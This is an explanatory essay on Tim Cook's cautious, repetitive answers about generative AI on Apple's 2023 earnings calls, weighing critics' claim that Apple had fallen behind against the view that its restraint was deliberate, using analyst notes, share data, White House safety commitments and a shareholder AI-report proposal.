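# Tim Cook's caution about generative AI on Apple's 2023 earnings calls

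## What Cook said on the four calls of 2023

Tim Cook was chief executive of Apple from 2011 to 2026. In 2023, the first full year after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, financial analysts asked him about artificial intelligence once on each of Apple's four quarterly earnings calls. He answered briefly and revealed little. In May he also urged caution, saying it was important to be "deliberate and thoughtful" and that "a number of issues" still needed sorting. Some people took this as an excuse from a company that had fallen behind, while others thought Apple had chosen to wait. They have continued to disagree since Cook left the job. When John Ternus succeeded him on 1 September 2026, Apple was still trying to catch up with its rivals in AI, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026).

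### Earnings calls and the ChatGPT boom

An earnings call is a telephone conference that a listed company holds every three months, usually on the day it publishes its results. On Apple's calls, a member of staff first reads a legal warning about forecasts. The chief executive and the chief financial officer (in 2023, Luca Maestri) then read prepared statements, and analysts, who research companies for banks and brokerages, ask a question or two each. Apple hand-picks the analysts, according to Snell (2023) in *This is Tim*, a series of full call transcripts on the website Six Colors.

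Apple's financial year ends in late September, so the first quarter of its fiscal 2023 was the holiday quarter at the end of 2022. The call of 2 February 2023 covered that quarter, the calls of 4 May and 3 August covered the next two, and the call of 2 November covered the fourth, which ended on 30 September (Apple, 2023).

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users within five days, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI (2022) warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and said that this would be hard to fix.

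The big technology companies still hurried to release AI products. By late January Google had issued a "code red" over launching them and proposed a shorter process for assessing their possible harms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, citing the New York Times. On 7 February, five days after Apple's first call of the year, Microsoft (2023) announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told journalists and analysts, as Semafor reported. Google released its chatbot, Bard, about six weeks later. Two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the release because they believed the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to a New York Times article that Communications Today reposted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

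Companies brought the subject to their investors too. Early in the year, references to AI and related terms on investor calls were running 77% above the level of a year before, as Tobin, Brown and Patnaik (2023), in *A.I. is the star of earnings calls as mentions skyrocket 77%*, reported. At the data firm FactSet, Butters (2023), in *Fewer S&P 500 Companies Discussing “AI” on Earnings Calls For Q3*, searched the transcripts of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. He found the term on 180 calls for the second quarter and 152 for the third, against a five-year average of 67. (It was no passing fashion: FactSet's count reached 306 in late 2025, according to Estrada (2025).)

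Most of this excitement concerned generative AI, whereas most of Cook's examples came from an older kind of machine learning. Machine learning means building software that learns patterns from data. Apple's Crash Detection, which arrived on its phones and watches in September 2022, is a good example. Apple (2022) collected motion-sensor readings in crash-test laboratories from head-on, rear-end, side-impact and rollover crashes of ordinary cars. It trained its algorithms on more than a million hours of driving and crash data, according to a company statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Video Testing Crash Detection Feature With Junkyard Vehicles* (2022). The algorithms use sensor readings to classify an event as a crash or not.

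Generative AI also learns from data, but it produces something new, such as a paragraph, a picture or a voice, so it can make different kinds of mistakes. A crash detector can miss a crash or report one that never happened, and engineers can count both errors. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can go wrong in ways nobody has listed beforehand, and its errors may read as smoothly as its correct answers.

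### February and May

Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked about AI on the February call, as a follow-up to a question about component prices. He mentioned what Apple's peers were doing and asked what role AI had in Apple's strategy, particularly in its services business, which includes the App Store and subscriptions. He also asked whether AI could help Apple earn more from its paying subscribers.

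Cook called AI "a major focus of ours". He said that crash detection, fall detection and the Apple Watch's electrocardiogram (ECG) function had "literally saved people's lives". He described AI as "a horizontal technology, not a vertical", meaning that it runs through everything a company makes and is not a separate line of business, and said it would therefore affect every Apple product and service. The answer runs to fewer than a hundred words in Snell's transcript and contains no warning or mention of subscribers.

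Pointing to AI already in use was not unusual. On the same day, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that AI had been "foundational to our ads business for the last decade", as Tobin and colleagues recorded. But Schindler also described what Google was doing with large language models in its search engine, while Cook did not mention language models.

Public debate about AI had intensified by the next call, on 4 May. In late March Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had joined others in seeking a moratorium on what supporters of the pause described as an "out-of-control race" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon presented generative AI as a big push for the future on their spring earnings calls. VentureBeat noted that Cook left AI out of his opening remarks. He did the same on the other three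 calls of the year, and spoke about it only when an analyst asked.

In May, Shannon Cross of Credit Suisse asked Cook an open-ended question about AI. She said it seemed to be "the topic of the year" and asked how he thought about it across Apple's products. She then asked for any thoughts he had on generative AI, adding that she was "not sure what you want to say on it".

Cook first declined to discuss future products. In the two sentences that people remember, he then said "I do think it's very important to be deliberate and thoughtful" in approaching "these things", and "there's a number of issues that need to be sorted", which he said people were already discussing in various places. He moved on at once to the potential, which he called "certainly very interesting". He said Apple had made "enormous progress" in building AI and machine learning into its products, and that fall detection,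 crash detection and ECG were saving lives. He finished by saying "We view AI as huge" and that Apple would keep weaving it into its products "on a very thoughtful basis".

The two cautious sentences make up about 40 of the answer's roughly 145 words in Snell's transcript. Bloomberg Law still used them for its headline that evening, *Apple’s Tim Cook Says AI Concerns Still Need to Be Sorted Out* (2023). The headline writer added the word "out". Press versions of the answer differ from the transcript by an occasional word, but never in a way that changes the meaning.

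Cook did not say which issues he meant. VentureBeat suggested some possible ones from the debate of the time: bias, the difficulty of explaining why a model gives a particular answer, and risks to society, on which the Biden administration had announced initiatives that same week. He could equally have meant the false answers that OpenAI had admitted to. The difference matters because Apple could respond to each concern differently. If he was concerned about false answers, Apple could wait for the technology to improve or work on the problem itself. If he was concerned about the law, Apple could wait for regulators. Concern about harm to society might be a reason to hold back even a product that worked. Cook's sentence is compatible with all of these, and with a general wish to sound responsible. He was more specific in a television interview that June, but never on the calls. Cross did not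 press him and next asked about moving production out of China, and none of the other ten analysts on the line returned to AI.

### August and November

Three days before Apple's August call, Randewich (2023) reported in *Companies double down on AI in June-quarter analyst calls* that companies were talking up AI even more than in the spring. On the call, Sidney Ho of Deutsche Bank told Cook that Apple's AI strategy seemed "quite different than many of your peers" and that the company did not talk much about how much it invested. He asked how that investment would turn into financial results, whether through faster upgrades, higher selling prices, or new services to charge for.

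Cook called AI and machine learning "core fundamental technologies" and went through the familiar list of features, adding two from iOS 17, the iPhone software due that autumn: Live Voicemail, which shows a message as text while the caller is still speaking, and Personal Voice. He then went beyond his earlier remarks, saying that Apple had been researching a wide range of AI technologies, "including generative AI for years", and would go on investing and "responsibly advancing our products with these technologies". On details, he said "we tend to announce things as they come to market" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He did not choose among Ho's three routes to revenue.

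In his opening remarks that day, Cook had described Personal Voice as a tool with which users could "create a synthesized voice that sounds just like them", according to Snell's transcript. Software that produces new speech is generative AI by any ordinary definition, so Apple did have a generative AI feature on the way in 2023. But Cook never presented it as generative AI, and it was an accessibility feature, far from a rival to ChatGPT.

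On 2 November Harsh Kumar of Piper Sandler asked what Apple was doing in generative AI and how it "might be able to monetize some of these efforts". Cook again started with the features already on sale. This time he added that customers might not think of them as AI because "we don't label them as such", and that Apple named them after what they did for the customer. He would not go into detail about generative AI, but said that work was under way and "we're investing quite a bit". He said Apple would do it "responsibly" and that customers would see products based on those technologies "over time". Cook did not say how Apple might make money from this work, and Kumar went on to ask about chips.

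AI came up once more on that call, in an answer about research and development. Richard Kramer of Arete Research noted that Apple's annual sales had grown by about $18 billion in two years and its research spending by about $8 billion, and asked what explained the rise in research spending. Cook named the Vision Pro headset, "AI and ML" (machine learning) and Apple's own chips, along with some things he could not talk about. He did not say how much of the increase went to each. Earlier on the call, Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley had asked whether capital spending would rise in the coming year. According to Snell's transcript, Maestri listed data centres among the main areas of investment but did not mention AI or announce an increase.

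### How the wording changed

After the November call, Jones (2023) complained in *Tim Cook keeps giving the same answer about Apple's generative AI plans* that Cook sounded at times as if he were reading from a script. That is fair for half of each answer. In August Cook called AI "integral to virtually every product that we build", and in November he changed only "build" to "ship". He also mentioned fall detection, crash detection and ECG on all four calls. All three features use an older kind of AI that recognises patterns. They were a reasonable answer to Rakers, who had asked about AI in general, but a much weaker one to Kumar, who had asked only about generative AI.

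Cook did not say "generative AI" in February, or in May, when Cross had just used the term. In August he said that Apple had been researching it for years, and in November that Apple was spending substantial money on it and that products would follow. In those two calls he also expressed less caution. He did not mention the unsorted issues again, and the only warning left was the word "responsibly", which he used both times in a statement about investment.

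"Deliberate and thoughtful" is also weak evidence of what Cook thought about chatbots, because Apple's executives talked about nearly everything that way in 2023. In February Cook said "We are thoughtful and deliberate" about Apple's approach to exchange rates, Covid and the economy. In August Maestri described Apple's cost control as "deliberate", and in November Cook used both adjectives about spending. Cook's remark about issues is stronger evidence, because he said nothing like it elsewhere on the four calls and had no obvious need to make it.

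Cook may have voiced concern only when a question invited it. Rakers, Ho and Kumar asked how AI would make money, while Cross asked what he thought of it, and he volunteered a worry only in his answer to her. No analyst asked about safety on any of the calls. The worry may also have reflected events that spring, when the moratorium letter was five weeks old and the White House was active on AI. Four short answers are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Analysts asked about AI in only four of their forty turns during the year.

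Cook was more consistent about secrecy. In May, August and November he declined to describe what Apple was working on, as he routinely did with unreleased products. A company would have kept quiet in this way whether it had a strong generative product in development or very little to show.

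## The case that Apple had fallen behind

Cook's critics thought he said little about generative AI because Apple had little to show. On 2 August 2023, the day before Apple's third call of the year, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, wrote that Apple's generative AI was "significantly behind its competitors". He therefore did not expect the company to "talk too much about AI". Haslam reported both remarks in *Apple's AI efforts 'significantly behind' ChatGPT and years away, top analyst claims*.

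The strongest argument was that Microsoft and Google had given the public chatbots while Apple had not, and that Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant and the obvious place for the new technology, was poor. Because Apple depends on selling devices, a much better assistant on another company's device could hurt it. When analysts gave Cook the chance to address these concerns, he talked about fall detection.

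Kuo was right about the call, where AI came up in only one exchange, near the end. But Apple is usually secretive, so its near silence could not confirm his explanation. To support their case, the critics had to rely on evidence from outside the calls.

### What rivals had and Apple lacked

Axios' *AI boosts tech firms' talking points more than bottom line* (2023) compared five big technology companies after their summer results. Meta had released Llama 2, a large language model that businesses could use for free. Google told investors that its cloud business had fifteen times as many generative AI customers in June as in April. Microsoft planned to charge $30 per user per month for an assistant inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. For Apple, Axios listed only the features Cook had mentioned, such as Live Voicemail and crash detection.

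Much of what Apple's rivals described was not yet available. Microsoft's Office assistant was not yet on general sale, Amazon's generative overhaul of its assistant Alexa was still a plan, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put off the details of his new AI features until later in the year. Revenue from generative AI was even further off. Microsoft and Amazon said AI had helped their cloud businesses, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave no firm figures for how generative AI would affect its search revenue, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, warned that growth from AI services "will be gradual". Apple clearly trailed in products that people could already use, but nobody had yet shown that this was hurting its business.

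The claim that Apple had nothing is slightly overstated. Apple had Personal Voice on the way, and in June it announced that iOS 17 would use language-model technology to improve autocorrect and dictation, according to Axios' *Apple moves cautiously on AI as other tech giants race ahead* (2023). Apple avoided the words "AI" and "large language model" and spoke of a "transformer", the network design that Google researchers proposed in 2017 and that made the later chatbots possible. But these keyboard improvements did not compete with ChatGPT. Jones was more careful in November, writing that Apple still had no generative AI product on the market to rival ChatGPT or Bard, and that criticism held all year.

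The June announcement is better evidence for the critics than anything Cook said to analysts. He did not use earnings calls to unveil products, but Apple presents the software that iPhone owners will get in the autumn each June. If a chatbot or a rebuilt Siri had been nearly ready, June was the natural time to show it.

Axios also explained why the gap might matter to Apple, then worth $3 trillion. Large companies can fall behind when the industry moves to a new platform, as it did with the internet and the smartphone, and generative AI might be another such move. Microsoft was building assistants into Windows, and Google and Amazon were planning to rebuild their own assistants, so rivals' hardware could become more attractive than Apple's.

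Apple's sales showed little sign of this. iPhone revenue fell by 2.4% in the June quarter, but smartphone sales had been declining across North America for some years, as Fast Company Middle East's *Apple doesn’t like being called an AI laggard* pointed out. iPhone sales rose the following quarter.

### Siri

The most detailed criticism of Siri came from John Burkey, a former Apple engineer who began working to improve it in 2014. He spoke to the New York Times for an article published in March, which Firstpost's *AI Race* (2023) reprinted. Siri was a "command-and-control" system, meaning that it could handle only a finite list of requests. It relied on an enormous database of words, including the names of musicians and restaurants, in nearly two dozen languages. Adding a few phrases could mean rebuilding the whole database, which took up to six weeks, and adding a new search tool could take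 almost a year. Burkey saw no way for Siri to become a creative assistant like ChatGPT.

A few weeks later, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple's own AI staff were also frustrated with Siri, according to Drapkin's *Tim Cook Thinks AI Will Be ‘Huge,’ but Where Is Apple’s ChatGPT?* (2023). Axios wrote in August that Siri had "languished even more" than Alexa and Google Assistant, but it gave no test results.

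Burkey's account explains why Siri was hard to improve, but it is weaker evidence of whether Apple could build a language model. Alexa and Google Assistant were also command-and-control systems, and Google developed Bard separately from its assistant, so a company with an outdated assistant could evidently still produce a chatbot. Drapkin similarly objected that trouble with one product does not prove that a company of Apple's size is lagging. Four months after ChatGPT's release, Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost* called it "pretty early to declare outright winners and losers." That was reasonable in March, but it became less persuasive each month that Siri stayed the same.

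### Kuo and Martin

Kuo's note is best known for its forecast about 2024, which was narrower than the headlines. He saw no sign that Apple would integrate "AI edge computing and hardware products" that year, according to Potuck (2023), in *‘No sign’ Apple will launch generative AI in 2024, says Kuo*. Edge computing means running software on the device itself, while most chatbots run in distant data centres. Kuo was mainly interested in the share price. In the rest of his sentence, quoted in BGR's *Apple Reportedly Won't Release AI In 2024*, he says that without such products AI could hardly lift the shares of Apple and its suppliers.

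The forecast was wrong even in its narrow form. In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, which needed the phone's own processor and was due in stages that autumn, although Evans (2024), in *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism*, estimated that it would not work on 80 or 90% of iPhones in use. Kuo may have missed this partly because he watches suppliers. That helps him notice new components, but the first features were to run on the iPhone 15 Pro, which was already on sale. His judgement that Apple was "significantly behind" is a separate claim, and neither Potuck nor Haslam reports what he based it on.

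In a note of 7 September 2023, Laura Martin of the investment bank Needham wrote that Apple lacked a strategy for generative AI and that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could overtake it in market value (Vlastelica, 2023, *Apple risks getting overtaken by bigger AI players, says Needham*). She argued that Apple was "not an arms dealer", meaning that it did not sell other companies the means to use AI. The other three had large cloud businesses, which let them run large language models (LLMs) more cheaply. Microsoft and Amazon had also started early, and she wrote that "late entrants to LLMs are doomed". In a television interview after the launch of the iPhone 15 that month, she called Apple "pretty far behind" the three and predicted that each would end up twice its size, according to Synthedia's *Apple is Far Behind Cloud Providers in Generative AI Says Needham Analyst*.

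Her judgement was mostly about cloud computing, a business in which Apple did not compete. She put Amazon among the leaders because it was going to host other companies' language models, so even by her standard a company could be ahead without having the best model. She thought every American company, including Apple, would have to use generative AI internally, and she believed Apple could keep its customers from defecting. She still recommended buying the shares, with a price target of $195, according to Fabino (2023), in *Apple, Tech Giants 'About To Get Dwarfed By Generative AI,' Analyst Warns*. Only her remark about late entrants is directly about whether Apple could make a good product of its own. It is also the boldest claim in the note, and it assumes that a latecomer has to build its own model rather than license one.

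### Complaints about what Cook said

Other criticisms were about communication. The financial news site MarketWatch counted six references to AI on Apple's summer call, all in the exchange with Sidney Ho, compared with 73 on Microsoft's and 90 on Alphabet's. The figures appear in Hetzner (2023), *Tim Cook answers critics about why Apple’s A.I. efforts seem so far*.

Such counts are rough even as measures of talk. Oreskovic (2023), in *Big Tech's buzzword season*, counted 82 mentions of AI by Alphabet's executives. He also counted 63 on Meta's call and only 11 mentions of the metaverse, the project that had given Meta its new name less than two years earlier. Oreskovic warned that a tally of buzzwords supports only limited conclusions and that analysts' questions affect it. Those questions certainly affected Apple's tally. Six of the eight analysts who spoke on Microsoft's October call asked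 about AI, according to Jones, while Apple got one such question per call.

The count also depends on the search term. A search for "AI" misses Cook's opening remarks about Personal Voice, for instance, and a company that labels everything "AI" will have a far higher count with the same products. Apple's six mentions were also above the S&P 500 average, which was 3.7 according to DailyAI.

The count does show that Apple chose not to bring up AI, since Cook could have put it in his prepared remarks, as other chief executives did. DailyAI quotes Dipanjan Chatterjee of the research firm Forrester calling this reticence "on-brand", and Apple defends its secrecy in similar terms. But investors did not learn how much Apple was spending on generative AI or what it expected in return. Alphabet could not tell them much about the return either, but it was at least willing to discuss what it was building.

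Jones's article of 2 November made the best-documented complaint about Cook's answers. She printed his opening sentence from that evening above the one from August and found a difference of three words. The comparison is fair, and it shows that Cook had prepared a reply and saw no reason to write a new one for a question specifically about generative AI. Jones acknowledged that chief executives often repeat themselves to emphasize a point and that Apple is famous for saying nothing about future products. She also noticed that "investing" in August had become "investing quite a bit" in November, and ended by wondering whether Cook was changing the message after all.

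### What investors did

The headline of the same article says that Cook's answer was "falling flat with investors", but Jones quotes no investor. She reports that Apple's shares fell about 3% in trading after the market closed. That evening Apple had also announced a fourth straight quarterly fall in revenue, its longest slump in 22 years, according to *Apple revenue drops for the fourth straight quarter* (Gurman, 2023). Because that news came out the same day, the fall in the shares is almost no evidence of how investors received Cook's remarks on AI. In August the shares were already down 1.3% immediately after the results came out, which suggests that investors were reacting to the results and not to his answer to Ho.

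The September drop is also weak evidence. Apple's shares fell 3.2% on the day of Martin's note, but Vlastelica linked the fall to China's plans to extend a ban on iPhones to state companies and government-backed agencies.

The clearest sign that investors wanted generative AI from Apple came in July, when Bloomberg reported that the company was testing a chatbot, which employees called "Apple GPT", and the shares gained 2.3% to reach a record $198.23, according to Fast Company Middle East. The shares rose even though the report suggested that Apple would probably not release the chatbot to the public. Investors apparently cared whether Apple was working on the technology, and Cook had told them nothing about it on the previous two calls.

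Over the year as a whole, Apple's shares did very well. A University of Maryland blog kept a running tally of the largest stocks. By *2023 Percentage Returns to 5 Largest Stocks (Saturday, September 2)* (2023), a month after the August call, Apple had gained 45.8% since January and Microsoft 37.0%. Two weeks later, after the news from China, Apple was slightly behind at 34.7% to Microsoft's 37.7%, as *2023 Percentage Returns to 5 Largest Stocks (Saturday, September 16)* (2023) records. The last of these posts, *2023 Returns To 5 Largest Stocks (Saturday, December 16)* (2023), has the following gains for the year to date:

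| | Gain in 2023, to mid-December |
|---|---|
| Apple | 52.1% |
| Microsoft | 54.6% |
| Alphabet | 50.3% |
| Amazon | 78.5% |
| Nvidia | 234.5% |
| Nasdaq index | 41.5% |
| S&P 500 index | 22.9% |

Apple was then worth $3.07 trillion, still more than any of the three companies that Martin expected to pass it. It had kept pace with the two companies that talked most about AI on their summer calls, although its revenue was shrinking that year.

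Apple's share price in 2023 doesn't show that investors approved of its AI strategy. Nearly all the large technology shares rose that year, and hopes of lower interest rates helped the whole market (Troise, 2023, *Stocks fool nearly everyone in 2023 with the S&P soaring 24%*). Some shareholders may have assumed that Apple would catch up, and others may not have cared. But if investors had believed that Apple had missed the most important technology in a generation, they would probably have marked its shares down relative to Microsoft's and Alphabet's, and by December they had not.

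The pressure on Apple became clearer in 2024. When Barclays advised clients in early January to hold less Apple stock, it still cited weak demand for iPhones, according to Fortune (2024). By May, analysts were calling Apple's AI plan "all that matters", as Jones reported in *Apple’s promised AI plan is ‘all that matters’, analysts say* (2024). A month later, Forrester's *Apple Is About To Cross Its AI Rubicon* still considered the early reticence on-brand but added that "the AI silence got deafening". Forrester also wrote that analysts had "harangued" Apple's executives on investor calls and that the stock market had penalised the company. That description fits 2023 poorly, since analysts seldom asked Apple about AI that year and its shares rose by about half.

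## The case that the restraint was deliberate

Cook's defenders gave two explanations for his reticence, and often conflated them. One was that Apple treated generative AI like any other new technology, working on it in private until it had something to sell. The other was that Cook held back because he worried about the harm generative AI could do. In June 2023, Digital Trends' *Apple CEO says he uses ChatGPT, weeks after Apple banned it* reported that Cook had said Apple was being patient with AI, and supported this with a quotation in which he worried about bias and misinformation. But the quotation is about taking care and doesn't mention waiting.

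Secrecy and concern about harm could both explain Cook's caution. A secretive company would be just as quiet about a harmless product, so his silence alone doesn't show that Apple was concerned about harm. If it was, there should be other signs, such as safety commitments, published rules or a willingness to explain how the company used AI.

### Apple's usual habits

Cook's silence about chatbots is unsurprising, given how guarded he and Apple's lawyers were on other subjects. In May he would not discuss demand in the current quarter beyond the company's forecast. In November, when an analyst asked about Apple's agreements with search companies, he replied that "we don't get into our commercial relationships in the call", according to Snell. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, Apple's lawyers listed parts of a business where a company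 might use AI, such as supply chains and financial planning. They added a footnote warning readers not to infer that Apple used AI in any of them. The SEC (2024) published the letter with its reply.

Cook already preferred to name features by what they do before he spoke to analysts in November. In a June television interview quoted in *Apple CEO Tim Cook is among the millions of users of ChatGPT* (Prakash, 2023), he said of the technology in Apple's products, "People don't necessarily think of it as A.I." A reader commenting in July under AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* (2023) argued that Apple, as a maker of both hardware and software, would naturally offer AI as practical features and had done so for years. Forrester's Chatterjee made a similar point about the company's style in calling the reticence "on-brand".

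Apple also has a record of entering markets late and doing well, as it did with digital music players, smartphones and smartwatches. In the June interview, the day after Apple unveiled its Vision Pro headset, Cook said the company had begun working on augmented reality long before "because we saw it as a big idea" (Zahn, 2023, *Apple CEO Tim Cook says Vision Pro is 'tomorrow's engineering, today'*). On this view, Apple can work seriously on a project for years without discussing it publicly.

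Apple may also have had a practical reason for taking longer. In November Cook told Harsh Kumar, who had moved on from generative AI to chips, that "we like to own the primary technologies in the products that we ship". A few minutes earlier he had called AI and machine learning fundamental technologies. Cook did not connect the two statements himself, but if he applied the same rule to language models, Apple would want to build its own, which takes longer than licensing someone else's.

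The late-entry argument can be used to excuse almost any delay, and people tend to remember the late products that succeeded. Siri doesn't fit the pattern. Prakash noted that Apple had once led in AI with its voice assistant, so Apple had been early in the field closest to chatbots and then lost its lead.

The Vision Pro also shows that Apple's secrecy has exceptions. Apple announced the headset in June 2023, ahead of its release early the following year, because it wanted developers to write apps for it. In November Cook talked freely about the developers' labs, the "blow-away" apps he had seen and the plan to sell the headset only in Apple's own stores. He would not discuss unannounced products, but Apple decides when to announce them. Its secrecy therefore explains why Cook didn't describe generative AI work on the calls, but not why Apple had announced so little of it.

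### Why fall detection did not answer the question

Cook's examples are a weaker part of the defence. Fall detection and the ECG function sort sensor readings into a few categories, as crash detection does. To build these features, Apple had to gather good data, train a model that could run on a watch and test it thoroughly. Some of these skills would help a company run a language model on a phone.

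But they are little evidence of whether Apple could make a good large language model. That takes an enormous amount of text, a great deal of computing power, and methods for controlling a system that can produce almost any sentence. A company could be excellent at detecting falls and still have no competitive language model.

The best defense of Cook is that he was explaining an approach. He saw AI as a component of Apple's products, and the watch features illustrate that well. But this doesn't address Kumar's question, which was only about generative AI.

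Cook also had better examples available in software Apple had already released. By November iPhone owners had iOS 17, whose autocorrect used the same basic network design as the language models behind chatbots, but he didn't mention it. He did mention Personal Voice, which generates speech, but only in the half of his answer about AI in general. When he came to generative AI, he gave no examples. Perhaps he thought a better keyboard would sound feeble next to ChatGPT. Whatever his reason, secrecy about unreleased products doesn't explain why he passed over the most relevant features Apple had on the market.

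### The week of the May remark

Concern about harm is a more interesting explanation, because it would mean Apple was holding back for the public's sake. Cook made his May remark in a week when AI risk was in the news. On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He feared that people would flood the internet with fakes until nobody could tell what was true. He said companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

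On 4 May, the day of Apple's call, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped by to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. So Cook was literally correct when he said that people were discussing the issues "in a number of different places".

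Neither Cook nor Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was at the meeting. The White House said it had not invited Zuckerberg because it wanted only companies "currently leading in the space" (Mollman, 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*). Officials evidently did not count Apple among the four leaders either.

The meeting makes Cook's remark sound sincere but rather ordinary. The four visitors agreed with the officials that day that developing proper safeguards would take more work. Two of them ran Microsoft and Google, which had been rushing out chatbots since February. Such a remark was therefore no sign that a company was moving slowly, because the heads of the fastest companies could say much the same thing.

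### What Cook said on television

Cook gave a fuller answer on 6 June, when Robin Roberts interviewed him for ABC's *Good Morning America*. Most of the interview was about the Vision Pro, but Roberts also asked the follow-up question about AI that no analyst had asked in May. She reminded him that he wanted to be "deliberate and thoughtful" and asked what his concerns were, according to a transcript Saul posted in *Tim Cook was asked about extinction risks from AI*.

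Cook said that large language models had "great promise", but that their power raised worries about "things like bias, things like misinformation, maybe worse in some cases". Roberts then mentioned that leaders in the field had warned of human extinction. The week before, Altman and hundreds of others had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Cook did not say whether he shared that fear, but replied that the field needed regulation and "guardrails". He added that AI was moving too quickly for regulators to keep up easily, so companies would have to regulate themselves as well.

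A reader of Saul's post complained that Cook had avoided the question about extinction. He had, although his phrase "maybe worse" could mean almost anything. Few chief executives would want to discuss human extinction in a breakfast television interview promoting a headset.

The interview is still the best evidence of what Cook meant on the May call. He named bias and misinformation as worries, and he presented them as effects on society rather than as engineering or legal problems. They fit generative AI well, since a chatbot can produce misinformation and a fall detector can't. But he had had a month to think of an answer, and these were the safest worries to name.

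He did not say that Apple had delayed or changed anything because of these dangers, or explain how it was regulating itself. He also did not sound opposed to the existing products being on the market. When asked about ChatGPT, he said "Of course I use it" and added that he was excited about it and that Apple was looking at it closely.

On 18 May, two weeks after the earnings call, the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had restricted employees' use of ChatGPT and other outside AI tools while it developed its own similar technology. The newspaper cited an internal document and unnamed sources, according to the Inquirer's *Apple restricts use of OpenAI’s ChatGPT for employees* (2023). Apple had also told staff not to use Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

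Apple restricted employees' use of chatbots because it was worried about its own secrets, not out of caution about AI in general. An employee might paste confidential material into a chatbot, and the company behind it could then use that material to train later models. Fortune (2023) noted that several other companies had reportedly imposed similar bans. The restrictions fit Apple's secrecy well and have almost nothing to do with bias or misinformation.

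### What "responsibly" committed Apple to

In August and November Cook told analysts that Apple would develop AI "responsibly", but he did not explain what that ruled out. Other companies made more definite promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. According to AppleInsider, the companies would have insiders and outsiders test AI products before release, share information about risks, and protect the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of unreleased models. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and report publicly on the risks of their systems.

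Apple did not sign, and AppleInsider could not find out why. One of its readers suggested the reason was that Apple had announced no AI product. That explanation is reasonable for July, since many of the commitments concerned the release of powerful models. It became less convincing in September, when eight more companies signed, including Adobe, IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is unclear whether the White House had invited Apple to join either group.

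Apple signed the White House AI commitments on 26 July 2024, a year after the first seven companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple Joins White House AI Security Commitment* (2024). By then it had announced Apple Intelligence and was preparing to release it. The delay did not make Apple reckless, and signing earlier would have proved little because nobody could enforce the promises. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) noted that experts had doubted them for that reason. But two of the promises, to look for bias and to label AI-generated content, dealt directly with the dangers Cook had named on television, so they would have been an easy place for Apple to start showing what it meant by "responsibly".

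One Apple shareholder, an investment arm of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, proposed that the company publish a report on how it used AI in its business and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, mentioned biased decisions about employees, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and faked media in elections.

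Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot. Its lawyers wrote to the SEC on 23 October 2023, ten days before the November call, and their letter closely resembles Cook's answer on that call. They called AI and machine learning "fundamental technologies" integral to virtually all of Apple's products, and cited Personal Voice, Live Voicemail, fall detection, crash detection and ECG. They also wrote that Apple was committed to "responsibly advancing its products", nearly the words Cook had used in August. This was evidently standard company language, which the lawyers were using to argue against disclosure.

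They argued that a company's choice of technology was ordinary business, which the rules let management exclude from a shareholder vote, and that such a broad report would amount to micromanagement. They treated ethical guidelines as ordinary business too. They wrote that bias against employees and the replacement of workers were old problems that could arise with or without AI, and that Apple's conduct and human rights policies already covered them. To support the claim that AI was nothing new, they quoted a 1988 press release in which John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, looked forward to greater use of "AI technologies".

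In June, Cook had said that language models were powerful enough to make him worry about bias. Apple's lawyers later wrote of bias as a familiar business matter. Their letter shows that Apple did not think Cook's concern obliged it to tell shareholders anything. It doesn't show that the concern was insincere, because the lawyers were discussing AI's use in personnel decisions and had to call the subject ordinary to win.

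SEC staff rejected the argument on 3 January 2024. They found that the proposal went beyond ordinary business and did not seek to micromanage Apple. Apple then advised shareholders to vote against it, and on 28 February they voted it down by 5.55 billion votes to 3.33 billion, according to the official count Apple (2024) filed. The 37.5% in favour was high for a proposal that management opposed. At the same meeting, a proposal on racial and gender pay gaps got 31%, and two other shareholder proposals got less than 2% each. Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* reported that the supporters included Norges Bank Investment Management and Legal & General, both among Apple's ten largest shareholders.

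The asset manager Candriam explained its vote in the PRI's database. It accepted that Apple's existing policies broadly covered the social issues in the proposal, but objected that they did not specifically address the harm AI might do, and noted that some of Apple's peers had made commitments on AI risk. The objection was reasonable, because a general code of conduct does not specify how a company will test a chatbot or when it will refuse to release one.

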